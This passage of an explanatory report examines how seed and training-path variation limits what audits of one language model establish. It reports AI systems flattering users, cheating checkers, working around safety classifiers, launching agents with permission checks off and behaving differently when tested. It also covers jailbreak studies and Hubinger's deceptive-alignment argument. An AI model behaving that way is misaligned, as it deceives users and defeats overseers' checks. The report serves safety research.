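| The reward for the Nerdy personality favored creature words | It tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked | Trace |
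| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction | Inference from a trace |
| Training on the model's own answers strengthened the habit | The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many creature words | Mostly conjecture |

None of these steps rests on a partial rerun, because OpenAI did not report one.

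The second step separates two explanations, as shocked quartz did. The figures imply that an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response elsewhere in ChatGPT. If the models had merely picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly. But the difference does not show that training was responsible, since an instruction to be playful could produce goblins by itself. The audit of the reward compared answers to the same task with and without the words, and found that training gave the models an incentive to use them.

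The fourth step is weaker. We would expect equal proportional growth if the habit spread from the Nerdy setting, but also if some other part of training encouraged creature words everywhere. We also can't infer much from it about how common the words were outside the setting. For example, the rate could double from 10% to 20% with the instruction and from 0.1% to 0.2% without it.

The last step describes a feedback loop in which Nerdy training makes the model write about goblins, some of its answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The search of the fine-tuning data found creature words but did not establish how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit could appear without the instruction. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so we cannot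 tell from its behavior whether the reward, the reused answers or something else sustained the habit.

A stronger test would start from the checkpoint before the Nerdy training and repeat that phase with and without the reward, using several seeds for each. If goblins spread to other conversations only in the runs with the reward, there would be experimental evidence for the fourth step. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, we will know that the two changes were effective in combination, but not which one mattered.

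The goblin case is still much better documented than an earlier one, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Fully testing such an explanation with three changes would take at least eight runs, one for each combination of including or omitting them, plus any repeats with new seeds.

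### Small-scale copies

Researchers can try to reproduce part of a frontier run with a smaller model, but this assumes that the same mechanism operates at both sizes and that the smaller run includes everything relevant. Cleland discusses a similar difficulty with the Miller–Urey experiment of 1953, which produced amino acids, some of the building blocks of life, by passing electrical sparks through a mixture of gases. The experiment showed one way amino acids can form. Scientists have since found that they form under many conditions, and most doubt that Earth's early atmosphere resembled the mixture, so the result is weak evidence about how life actually began.

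Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the goblin case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion weights on answers that all contained the word "goblin", under one fixed instruction, then tested the models under other instructions. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the larger model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that instruction and 50.5% under the others. When it was a playful mentor instruction, which resembles the Nerdy one, the gap between these rates was 61.9 percentage points in one experiment, so the habit was mostly limited to the training instruction.

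Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any special instruction, then trained it under other instructions to praise users before solving a problem. The average gap for this second habit was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. Researchers can therefore misjudge how far a habit spreads if they test it on a small copy that lacks the original model's training history.

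The copy also learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the researchers gave a model programming problems with a checker that it could cheat. It cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training instruction and on 53.6% under an instruction that prohibited cheating. Habits learned from rewards can therefore spread, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but how far a habit spreads seems to depend on details that differ between the copy and the original.

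An effect found in small models can also hold in larger ones even if the explanation for it does not. Studies of the bracket warm-up described earlier, using models with up to a billion weights, had attributed its benefit to grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found a benefit in models with 7 billion weights, but grammar scores did not consistently track it. Only warm-up tasks that made models better at retrieving distant text produced the benefit. A developer who relied on the small models would have been right to use the warm-up but would probably have misunderstood why it worked.

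A new training run may reproduce only part of how an earlier model developed. During training, the Pythia models go through a stage of preferring the wrong name in sentences that mention two people, then recover. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) trained two new models on ordinary web text. Both preferred the wrong name for long stretches of training, but neither showed Pythia's strong recovery. The early stage is therefore not unique to Pythia, but the runs do not show what causes the recovery.

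### Rerunning the last stage

Repeating only the final phase of training takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, and it uses the real model. This approach assumes that the behavior being studied arose in that phase. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined a harmful behavior that emerged in the OLMo 2 language models during preference training. In this phase, a model learns from pairs of answers labelled as better and worse. The researchers ranked the training pairs by how much each seemed to contribute to the behavior, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the phase from the checkpoint before it. They also repeated it on the unchanged data for comparison.

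Outsiders could do this only because Ai2, the institute that built OLMo 2, had kept and published the records they needed. Ai2 says these included the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations.

Researchers can test a tracing method by planting a cause for it to find. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* added goblins to the answers in a set of preference data, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, often in unrelated contexts. The paper's method found the planted examples, which shows that it can find a known cause in the data, but not that every unwanted habit has a cause there.

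*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rerun part of pretraining with altered data, given a checkpoint, the optimizer's state at that point and the data in their original order. To test how a model learned that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a researcher could find the documents that mention both Paris and France, change them so that they no longer mention both, and repeat that part of training. Nadkarni and colleagues applied the procedure to factual knowledge and gender bias, and found that the documents picked out by current methods did not fully explain either.

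All reruns that start from one checkpoint share the training that came before it. Suppose that pretraining left a model unusually prone to learning a harmful habit. Every rerun of post-training might then produce the habit, and removing some of the post-training data might prevent it. A researcher could correctly conclude that the data mattered but never discover that most other pretrained models would not have learned the habit from the same data.

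### Comparing model versions

Comparing versions needs no new training, but it assumes that the versions differ mainly in the factor under study. Cleland describes a similar method in astronomy, where astronomers compare many stars that brighten and fade regularly to find how the length of the cycle relates to brightness. They cannot change one property of a star while keeping the rest the same, so the stars they happen to observe may be unusual in some other way.

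In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting while GPT-5.4 was in use, and goblin mentions fell. The company attributes the fall to that one change, which is plausible because so many of the mentions came from the setting. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 provides weaker evidence, because they came from different training runs and OpenAI has not published everything that changed between them. Successive versions are also not independent. If answers from one model become training data for the next, a habit shared by three versions may have arisen only once.

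### What a scaling trend can predict

Developers can predict some properties of a large run without repeating it. If a quantity follows a smooth trend as models grow, they can measure it in small models and extrapolate. This works best when differences between seeds are small compared with the trend, as they usually are for average loss.

The K2 team, for example, trained four models with between 3.7 billion and about 36 billion weights on the same 22 trillion tokens, adjusting the learning rate and other settings to each model. To compare their progress, it divided each model's loss by that model's final loss. On this scale, a model whose loss fell from 1.2 to 1.0 over the second half of training and one whose loss fell from 0.96 to 0.80 would both start that half at 1.2. The four curves nearly coincided throughout training. Dividing by the final loss forces the curves to meet only at the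 end, so their earlier agreement is a real regularity. A developer could use it to notice early that a large run was going wrong.

The same runs differed greatly in stability. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights were trained on identical batches at every step, but the smaller one had 509 spikes and 43 rollbacks, while the larger one had 105 spikes and 13 rollbacks. Even without the abandoned branches, the smaller model's loss curve had 403 spikes and the larger one's had 100. The two curves still had nearly the same shape, so two runs can share a trend in the loss without being equally stable. A model can also learn particular habits that do not show in the loss. According to OpenAI, the goblins did not show up as a failed evaluation or a jump in a training metric, so an accurate forecast of the loss would not have revealed them.

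## Safety behaviour across repeated runs

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past those refusals. A weakness that comes from the training data or the safety training should appear in other models made the same way, but one that comes from the particular pretraining run may not. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, separates these possibilities by repeating both pretraining and safety training.

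### One hundred and fifty models with the same safety training

This historical-difference experiment started with 75 published models of one billion weights each, covering 25 data recipes (pretraining datasets with different sources and filters) with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The researchers gave each model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models.

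Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An automated judge identified refusals, and a model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its answers that were not refusals. The researchers correlated the failure rates of each pair of models across the prompts.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

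corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A · reliability of B)

A model's reliability is the correlation expected between two separate sets of 20 answers from that model. For one data recipe, models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation was 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984. The table below gives the averages over all 25 data recipes, with the square of the correlation in the last column.

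| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Variation in one model's failure rates that the other's can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 61% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for every data recipe.

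Models that share neither a run nor a data recipe still correlate at 0.779, partly because some prompts make almost every model fail and others almost none. The researchers could estimate this common difficulty for 1,212 of the prompts. When they subtracted it, the gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share only a data recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

A model's pattern of failures could identify its pretraining run. Using 50 randomly chosen prompts, the researchers could pick out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and even with nearly all the prompts they succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases. The most effective of 91 attack methods also changed between runs, which matters to anyone who audits a single model. It was the same in 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining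 run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data recipe.

These models are far smaller than frontier models. For one data recipe, the gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gap could shrink in much larger models, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models converged faster.

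### Repeating a run from the same seed

In these models, the pretraining seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order. The researchers pretrained one published model twice more with its original seed, so the runs differed only through hardware nondeterminism and some differences in machines and software. After post-training, models from different runs of this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the figure was 0.985 for models from the same run and 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds. Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between models with different seeds and models from the same run.

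Even this small benefit is uncertain. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the run it copied, but almost as strongly, at 0.828, with two runs from other seeds. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The study's margins of error account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of pretraining runs, and this comparison had only five pretraining runs.

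Two more reruns completed a small crossed experiment on two published runs. Each rerun combined the starting weights of one published run with the data order of the other.

| What the two pretraining runs share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing either one therefore had no detectable benefit. The 95% interval for each effect ran from −0.008 to 0.006, so any benefit in these runs was probably tiny. The correct baseline is 0.823, not 0.814, because this experiment used a different set of models.

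The result fits the earlier experiments with tiny changes to a single starting weight. Same-seed runs already had different weights after the first training step. By the end of training, the reruns were about 94% as far from the original as runs with different seeds were from each other. The models that correlate at 0.984 share the finished pretrained weights, not just the seed.

### How often models fail

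A correlation does not measure the overall failure rate. If one model fails 10%, 20% and 30% of the time on three prompts and another fails 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, their failure rates have a correlation of 1, although the second model is much less safe. The researchers therefore analysed each model's average failure rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

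The choice of data thus substantially affected how often models failed but had little effect on which prompts they failed on. Even the overall failure rate was hard to estimate from one model, which typically differed from its data recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model of each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. Averaging three pretraining runs would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

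The absolute failure rates depend heavily on the automated judge. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand, and their labels implied a failure rate of 29.7%, while the judge's implied 54.9%. The judge missed few real failures but counted many refusals as failures. Correcting for this lowered the average failure rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Such errors could also inflate the correlations, because models from the same pretraining run give similar answers and the judge may misread them in the same way. To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The correlation was still higher between models that shared a pretraining run, but the difference was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels. The 95% interval, from 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero but is wide, so it supports the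 direction of the difference much better than its size.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on each of two collections of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds per combination. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

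Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations. The amount varied, and in the most extreme case the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Some of that range comes from randomness in the answers. If each model's 440 results were independent, five equally harmful models would typically differ by 0.04 or 0.05 from lowest to highest. The observed range of 0.09 is about twice that, but Fraser and colleagues picked out this case because its range was the widest.

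The content of the training data made a clearer difference. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than when they used answers written by people. The loss of safety therefore came mainly from the human-written answers, while the seed affected how large the loss appeared.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

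Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, most prominently in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each.

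For each of two seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 models on insecure code and another on secure code. The secure-code copy served as a control because any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted the effect as present if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy. Two models met this standard with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

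| Model | Weights | Extra misalignment, first seed | Extra misalignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

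The count of two models in 12 makes the seed seem to matter more than the scores do. All three mixed cases moved in the same direction with both seeds, and Llama's non-significant 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02. The seed may have changed the size of the effect, which the significance test then classified as present or absent. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often the effect occurs. If it appeared in half of all runs, both seeds would show it a quarter of the time, and neither would another quarter of the time.

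Larger models were generally more misaligned, and size and severity had a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. Small models may therefore be unsuitable for studying this behavior. The training data also mattered. All 12 models in a second experiment became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, a subject closer to the test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

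The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed and up to step 12 with the other. By those points it had learned 97% and 75% of the coding task. A developer who chose a safe stopping point based on one run might stop too late in the next. These comparisons depend on an automated judge, and a second one agreed with it only moderately (kappa = 0.65).

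### Branches that differ only in their last data

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated only the fine-tuning, so their results don't show how another pretraining run would have changed a model's response to fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) altered a small part of pretraining. They took a one-billion-weight model already trained on 49 billion tokens, made six copies, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way on example answers, which included refusals.

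At that point the branches scored within about one point of one another on tests of refusal, instruction-following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then gave them identical preference training to make their answers more helpful. They also used reinforcement learning to train two of the branches on an arithmetic task. The table shows how far refusal fell in those two branches, in percentage points.

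| Later training | Branch that ended on web text | Branch that ended on safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |

Neither kind of training targeted refusals, and both branches learned the arithmetic equally well. The branch with safety text did not start with more refusals, so a test before this stage could not have predicted that it would keep more of them.

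The order of the data also mattered. Two further branches trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Preference training reduced refusal by an average of 21 points across three tests when the safety text came last, and by 36 points when it came first. This is direct evidence of path dependence, because only the order differed.

Lu and colleagues used three seeds for the later phases and the evaluation, so these figures may miss variation from repeating the 500-million-token stage. The effect had the same direction in a second model family, although its branches were not equally matched at the start. The benefit shrank as the last stage became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The branch with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and the two branches'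 outputs received similar harmfulness scores from a classifier.

### Subliminal learning

Starting from the same original model can also affect what one model learns from another. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait. In one experiment, the researchers made a teacher prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

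A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose two weights, u and v, both start at 0. The model's tendency to write certain numbers is u + v, and its preference for owls is u. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which raises its number tendency to 1. A student trained to match only the numbers will raise u and v equally, because both contribute equally, until each is 0.5. Its preference for owls therefore rises to 0.5. In a model from another pretraining run, the owl preference might depend on a third weight, and matching the numbers would leave that preference unchanged.

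In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in real language models. Most of the effect depended on one direction in the models' internal activity. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why the transfer usually fails between them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports such a failure for the skill of counting letters. A student from a different base model scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's.

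The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it usually disappeared if the standing instruction given to the student changed between training and testing. The seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the one used to train the student. They saw no transfer when they updated all the student's weights instead of a small added set, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full training with a variant of the method.

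Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student need to share their starting weights, but in the partial reruns described above, sharing them added nothing. The two results are compatible because the models shared weights at different stages of training. In the language-model experiments on subliminal learning, teacher and student start as copies of the same pretrained model, like the pairs that correlated at 0.984. The partial reruns shared only their initial random weights, then diverged throughout pretraining.

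Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested both kinds of sharing with number sequences. They trained many students on each kind of teacher and counted those whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student. These are the results for Pythia models, mostly with 160 million weights:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
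|---|---|---|
| The finished pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred without shared starting weights, but sharing the finished model had by far the largest effect. Sharing random starting weights gave some advantage in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues found no such advantage in OLMo models from the collection that the 150-model study used. Among students that exceeded every control, the median gain was 9.6 points for copies of one model, 2.1 for models that shared only their random starting weights and 2.5 for models that shared neither those weights nor their training data.

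Students that were copies of the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage when they learned from its probabilities for every possible next token, rather than from numbers it had written. Those probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation.

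## What an audit of one trained model can establish

An auditor looks for unwanted behavior in a trained model by testing its answers, inspecting its internal activity, or both. The findings might support three different claims:

- The checkpoint that the auditor examined behaves in a certain way.
- Other models from the same recipe behave in that way too.
- Some part of the recipe causes the behavior.

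Variation between seeds does not affect the claim about the checkpoint, because the developer releases the same weights that the auditor tested. It weakens the claim about other models and makes a causal claim hard to defend with evidence from one run.

### The checkpoint itself

Suppose a model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the requests that users send. Its failure rate on such requests is about 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Training with a different seed might have produced a model that fails 10% of the time, but that would not change the estimate for the model in use.

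The estimate assumes that the developer releases the model the auditor tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final checkpoints unless it specifies otherwise. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test different versions of a model, including versions without harmlessness training. Those tests can show what the model is able to do, but they are not direct evidence of how the released version responds to a harmful request.

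An audit can easily miss rare behavior. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of cases the model worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 trials, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit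 transcripts. cheema objects that the company did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Auditing more seeds would not solve this problem, which comes from the difference between tests and real use.

### Why one run cannot reveal the spread

Suppose every model trained with recipe A fails on 3% of prompts. Recipe B produces the same failure rate in nine runs out of ten, but a 40% failure rate in the tenth. An auditor who examines one model and measures a 3% failure rate cannot tell which recipe produced it. Testing a million more prompts would make the estimate for that model more precise but would not help distinguish A from B. The standard formula for the variance between runs is undefined for a single run, because it divides by n − 1, where n is the number of runs.

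Several clean audits can at least limit how common bad models are. Let p be the share of runs that produce a model with the problem in question. If the runs are independent and the audits faultless, the chance that n audits all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Real audits miss some bad models. If each training run produces a bad model with probability p, and an audit detects a bad model with probability s, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − sp)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is then the limit for an audit that never misses, divided by s.

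| Runs audited, all clean | Faultless audits | Audits that detect 80% of bad models | Audits that detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 63% | 79% | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% | 10% |

"No limit" means that clean results would appear more than 5% of the time even if every run were bad. The 95% in the first row is an upper limit, not an estimate, so one clean audit does not make it likely that most runs are bad. A developer who had repeated similar recipes and seen little variation might reasonably expect a much lower figure, but only because of those earlier runs.

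The calculation also depends on what the runs share. Ten models post-trained separately from the same pretrained model count as ten runs only for claims about post-training that model. For claims about the whole recipe, they include just one pretraining run. The method's misses also have to be independent across models. If it cannot detect a kind of problem, it will miss that problem in all 59 models, and the limit will be meaningless.

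### Testing the auditing methods

To estimate how often a method detects a problem, researchers plant the problem in a model, called a model organism, and check whether the method finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the result depends on how the problem was planted.

Researchers gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They made 61 test models, using seven training methods and two base models with about a billion weights each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four methods of inspecting a model's internal activity. One was the activation oracle, a language model that describes another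 model's activity in words. A second language model tried to guess the quirk from these descriptions.

Even among models that showed the same quirk equally often, some were much easier to audit than others. The training method that made auditing easiest varied from quirk to quirk. One method mixed the quirk data into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental habit might arise. For nearly every quirk, activation oracles had their lowest or second-lowest accuracy on models trained this way. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the submarine data with synthetic examples, the quirk was generally harder to find.

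Another 96 models were made by training one of two base models on answers from a quirky version of the other. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on these, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. These figures only roughly approximate a detection rate, because an auditor can make many attempts on one model. If they were detection rates, ten clean audits would limit the share of bad runs to 63% at the higher rate and set no limit at the lower one. A method that succeeds on one or two test models may therefore have a much lower detection rate on a model that acquired its problem in another way.

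In this study, the seed mattered much less than the training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues retrained each of the seven cake-baking models with two more data orders, and the detection scores barely changed. But the cake-baking quirk was generally hard to detect, so the scores had little room to fall, and every repeat started from the same pretrained model.

Planting a problem can also have side effects. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that the training may make a test model less coherent or capable, so a method might detect that damage rather than the planted problem. When Anthropic rebuilt a test model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward system, the goal carried over to new situations less well after ordinary fine-tuning than after preference training. Two test models trained to have the same flaw may therefore end up with different ones.

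### Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment

Behavioral audits would have the most trouble with a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he assumes training so demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its developer wants. A deceptive model and an honest one would then behave identically in training, like the networks that learned shape and colour. The inductive biases of training would determine which one it produces.

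For high path dependence, Hubinger's account has four steps:

1. The model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, if the coin in a game is always on the right, it learns to go right.
2. Training improves both these substitutes and the model's understanding of the world. Each improvement brings diminishing returns, so the model probably understands the training process before its goals are exactly right.
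3. Its performance then improves if it acts on what it knows about the developer's wishes. Making it care about those wishes would take many small corrections. Turning one of its existing goals into a long-term goal would be a shorter route, because the model would then have its own reason to comply.
4. Once the model complies perfectly, training has little reason to change the goal.

If path dependence is low, Hubinger expects nearly every run to reach a simple solution. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, because many different long-term goals would give it a reason to comply. Few goals match the developer's, so an honest model needs a more complicated one. Deception takes extra computation, because the model has to work out that complying serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this would prevent deception, since developers keep building models that can do more computation.

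Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and concluded that deception was the default under both high and low path dependence. Wheaton disagrees in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that deceptive alignment requires four separate properties, including goal-directed behavior. Another objection, to the simplicity argument, is that a deceptive model has to represent the developer's wishes to fake compliance, and an honest model could use the same representation without a separate goal of its own.

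Hubinger's evidence about path dependence was also limited. He cited the 100 BERT models as a sign that path dependence is high, but they show only that outcomes vary, which would also happen if chance late in training decided the outcome. He cited networks that eventually learn an exact method for arithmetic as a sign that it is low, but Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same general algorithm can use different representations. Hubinger described high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum.

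What an audit could establish depends on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is low, an audit that could detect deception in one run would be informative about nearly every run of the same training recipe. If it is high, the audit would be informative mainly about that run, but the developer could inspect the run early, before the model had any incentive to deceive. Repeating a behavioral test that deceptive models always pass would not help in either case.

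In 2022 Hubinger said that language models did not yet understand their own situation well enough to be deceptive. Recent results on test awareness suggest that this is no longer safe to assume, although a model can recognize a test without having a hidden goal. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but nobody knows how often such monitoring would detect deception if it were present.

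### Predictive multiplicity

Researchers who study automated decisions about people encountered an older form of this problem, which they call predictive multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines a task as having predictive multiplicity if some model's error is within a tolerance ε of the best model's and the two models make different predictions for at least one person.

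Discrepancy and ambiguity are two common measures of disagreement between models that perform almost equally well. Suppose a bank's best model scores ten loan applicants, and two other models perform almost as well. One disagrees with the best model about Ann and Bob, and the other disagrees with it about Cem, Dee and Eva. The discrepancy is 30%, the largest share of applicants on whom any single competitor disagrees with the best model. The ambiguity is 50%, the share on whom at least one competitor disagrees with it.

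*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% when models within one percentage point of the best were counted. In data on violent reoffending, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. Risk scores can conflict even when the final decisions agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two almost equally good models assign the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

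These measures come from a deliberate search for models that disagree, so they show what is possible rather than how often retraining would change a decision. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) instead used repeated training and compared which features each model relied on. On medical and criminal-justice data, equally accurate models often fell into separate groups. However, the method rescales every difference from the average to the same length, so it can make tiny differences look like distinct groups. It also typically needs a few hundred runs, which is practical only for small models.

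One remedy is to report the range of predictions from nearly equal models and have a person review cases where the range is wide. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proposes using the disagreement to improve the models. Suppose one model gives a group of people an average risk of 10%, the other gives them 40%, and 35% of the group have the outcome. The first model's predictions for this group are too low, so its developer can raise them. Repeating this for other groups brings the two models' predictions closer together and makes them more accurate. The procedure needs recorded outcomes for enough similar people, so it would not help with a language model's behavior in situations that have not yet arisen.

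### Retrained models and successors

A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe needs a new audit, because even models with identical safety training can fail on different jailbreaks. A successor usually differs in its recipe as well as its training run. The sentence that sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. An auditor who tested only the earlier model might have concluded that telling Claude about a test makes little difference.

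Recent system cards mostly compare a model with its predecessors. The summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card compares them with models such as Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and neither the summary nor the table of contents mentions a second run of the same recipe. Part of the risk assessment describes how the new model changes the analysis in an earlier report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says its overall assessment of misalignment risk "remains" low, as in the company's August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the alignment section of the next card is an update presented "as a delta".

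A developer can reasonably start from an earlier assessment if it also tests the new model, as Anthropic does. But comparing one run of each recipe cannot separate the effect of the new recipe from random variation between runs. Fast development adds to the difficulty. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Astra's successor already existed by the time one commentator reviewed Astra's safety evidence in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*.

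### Claims about causes

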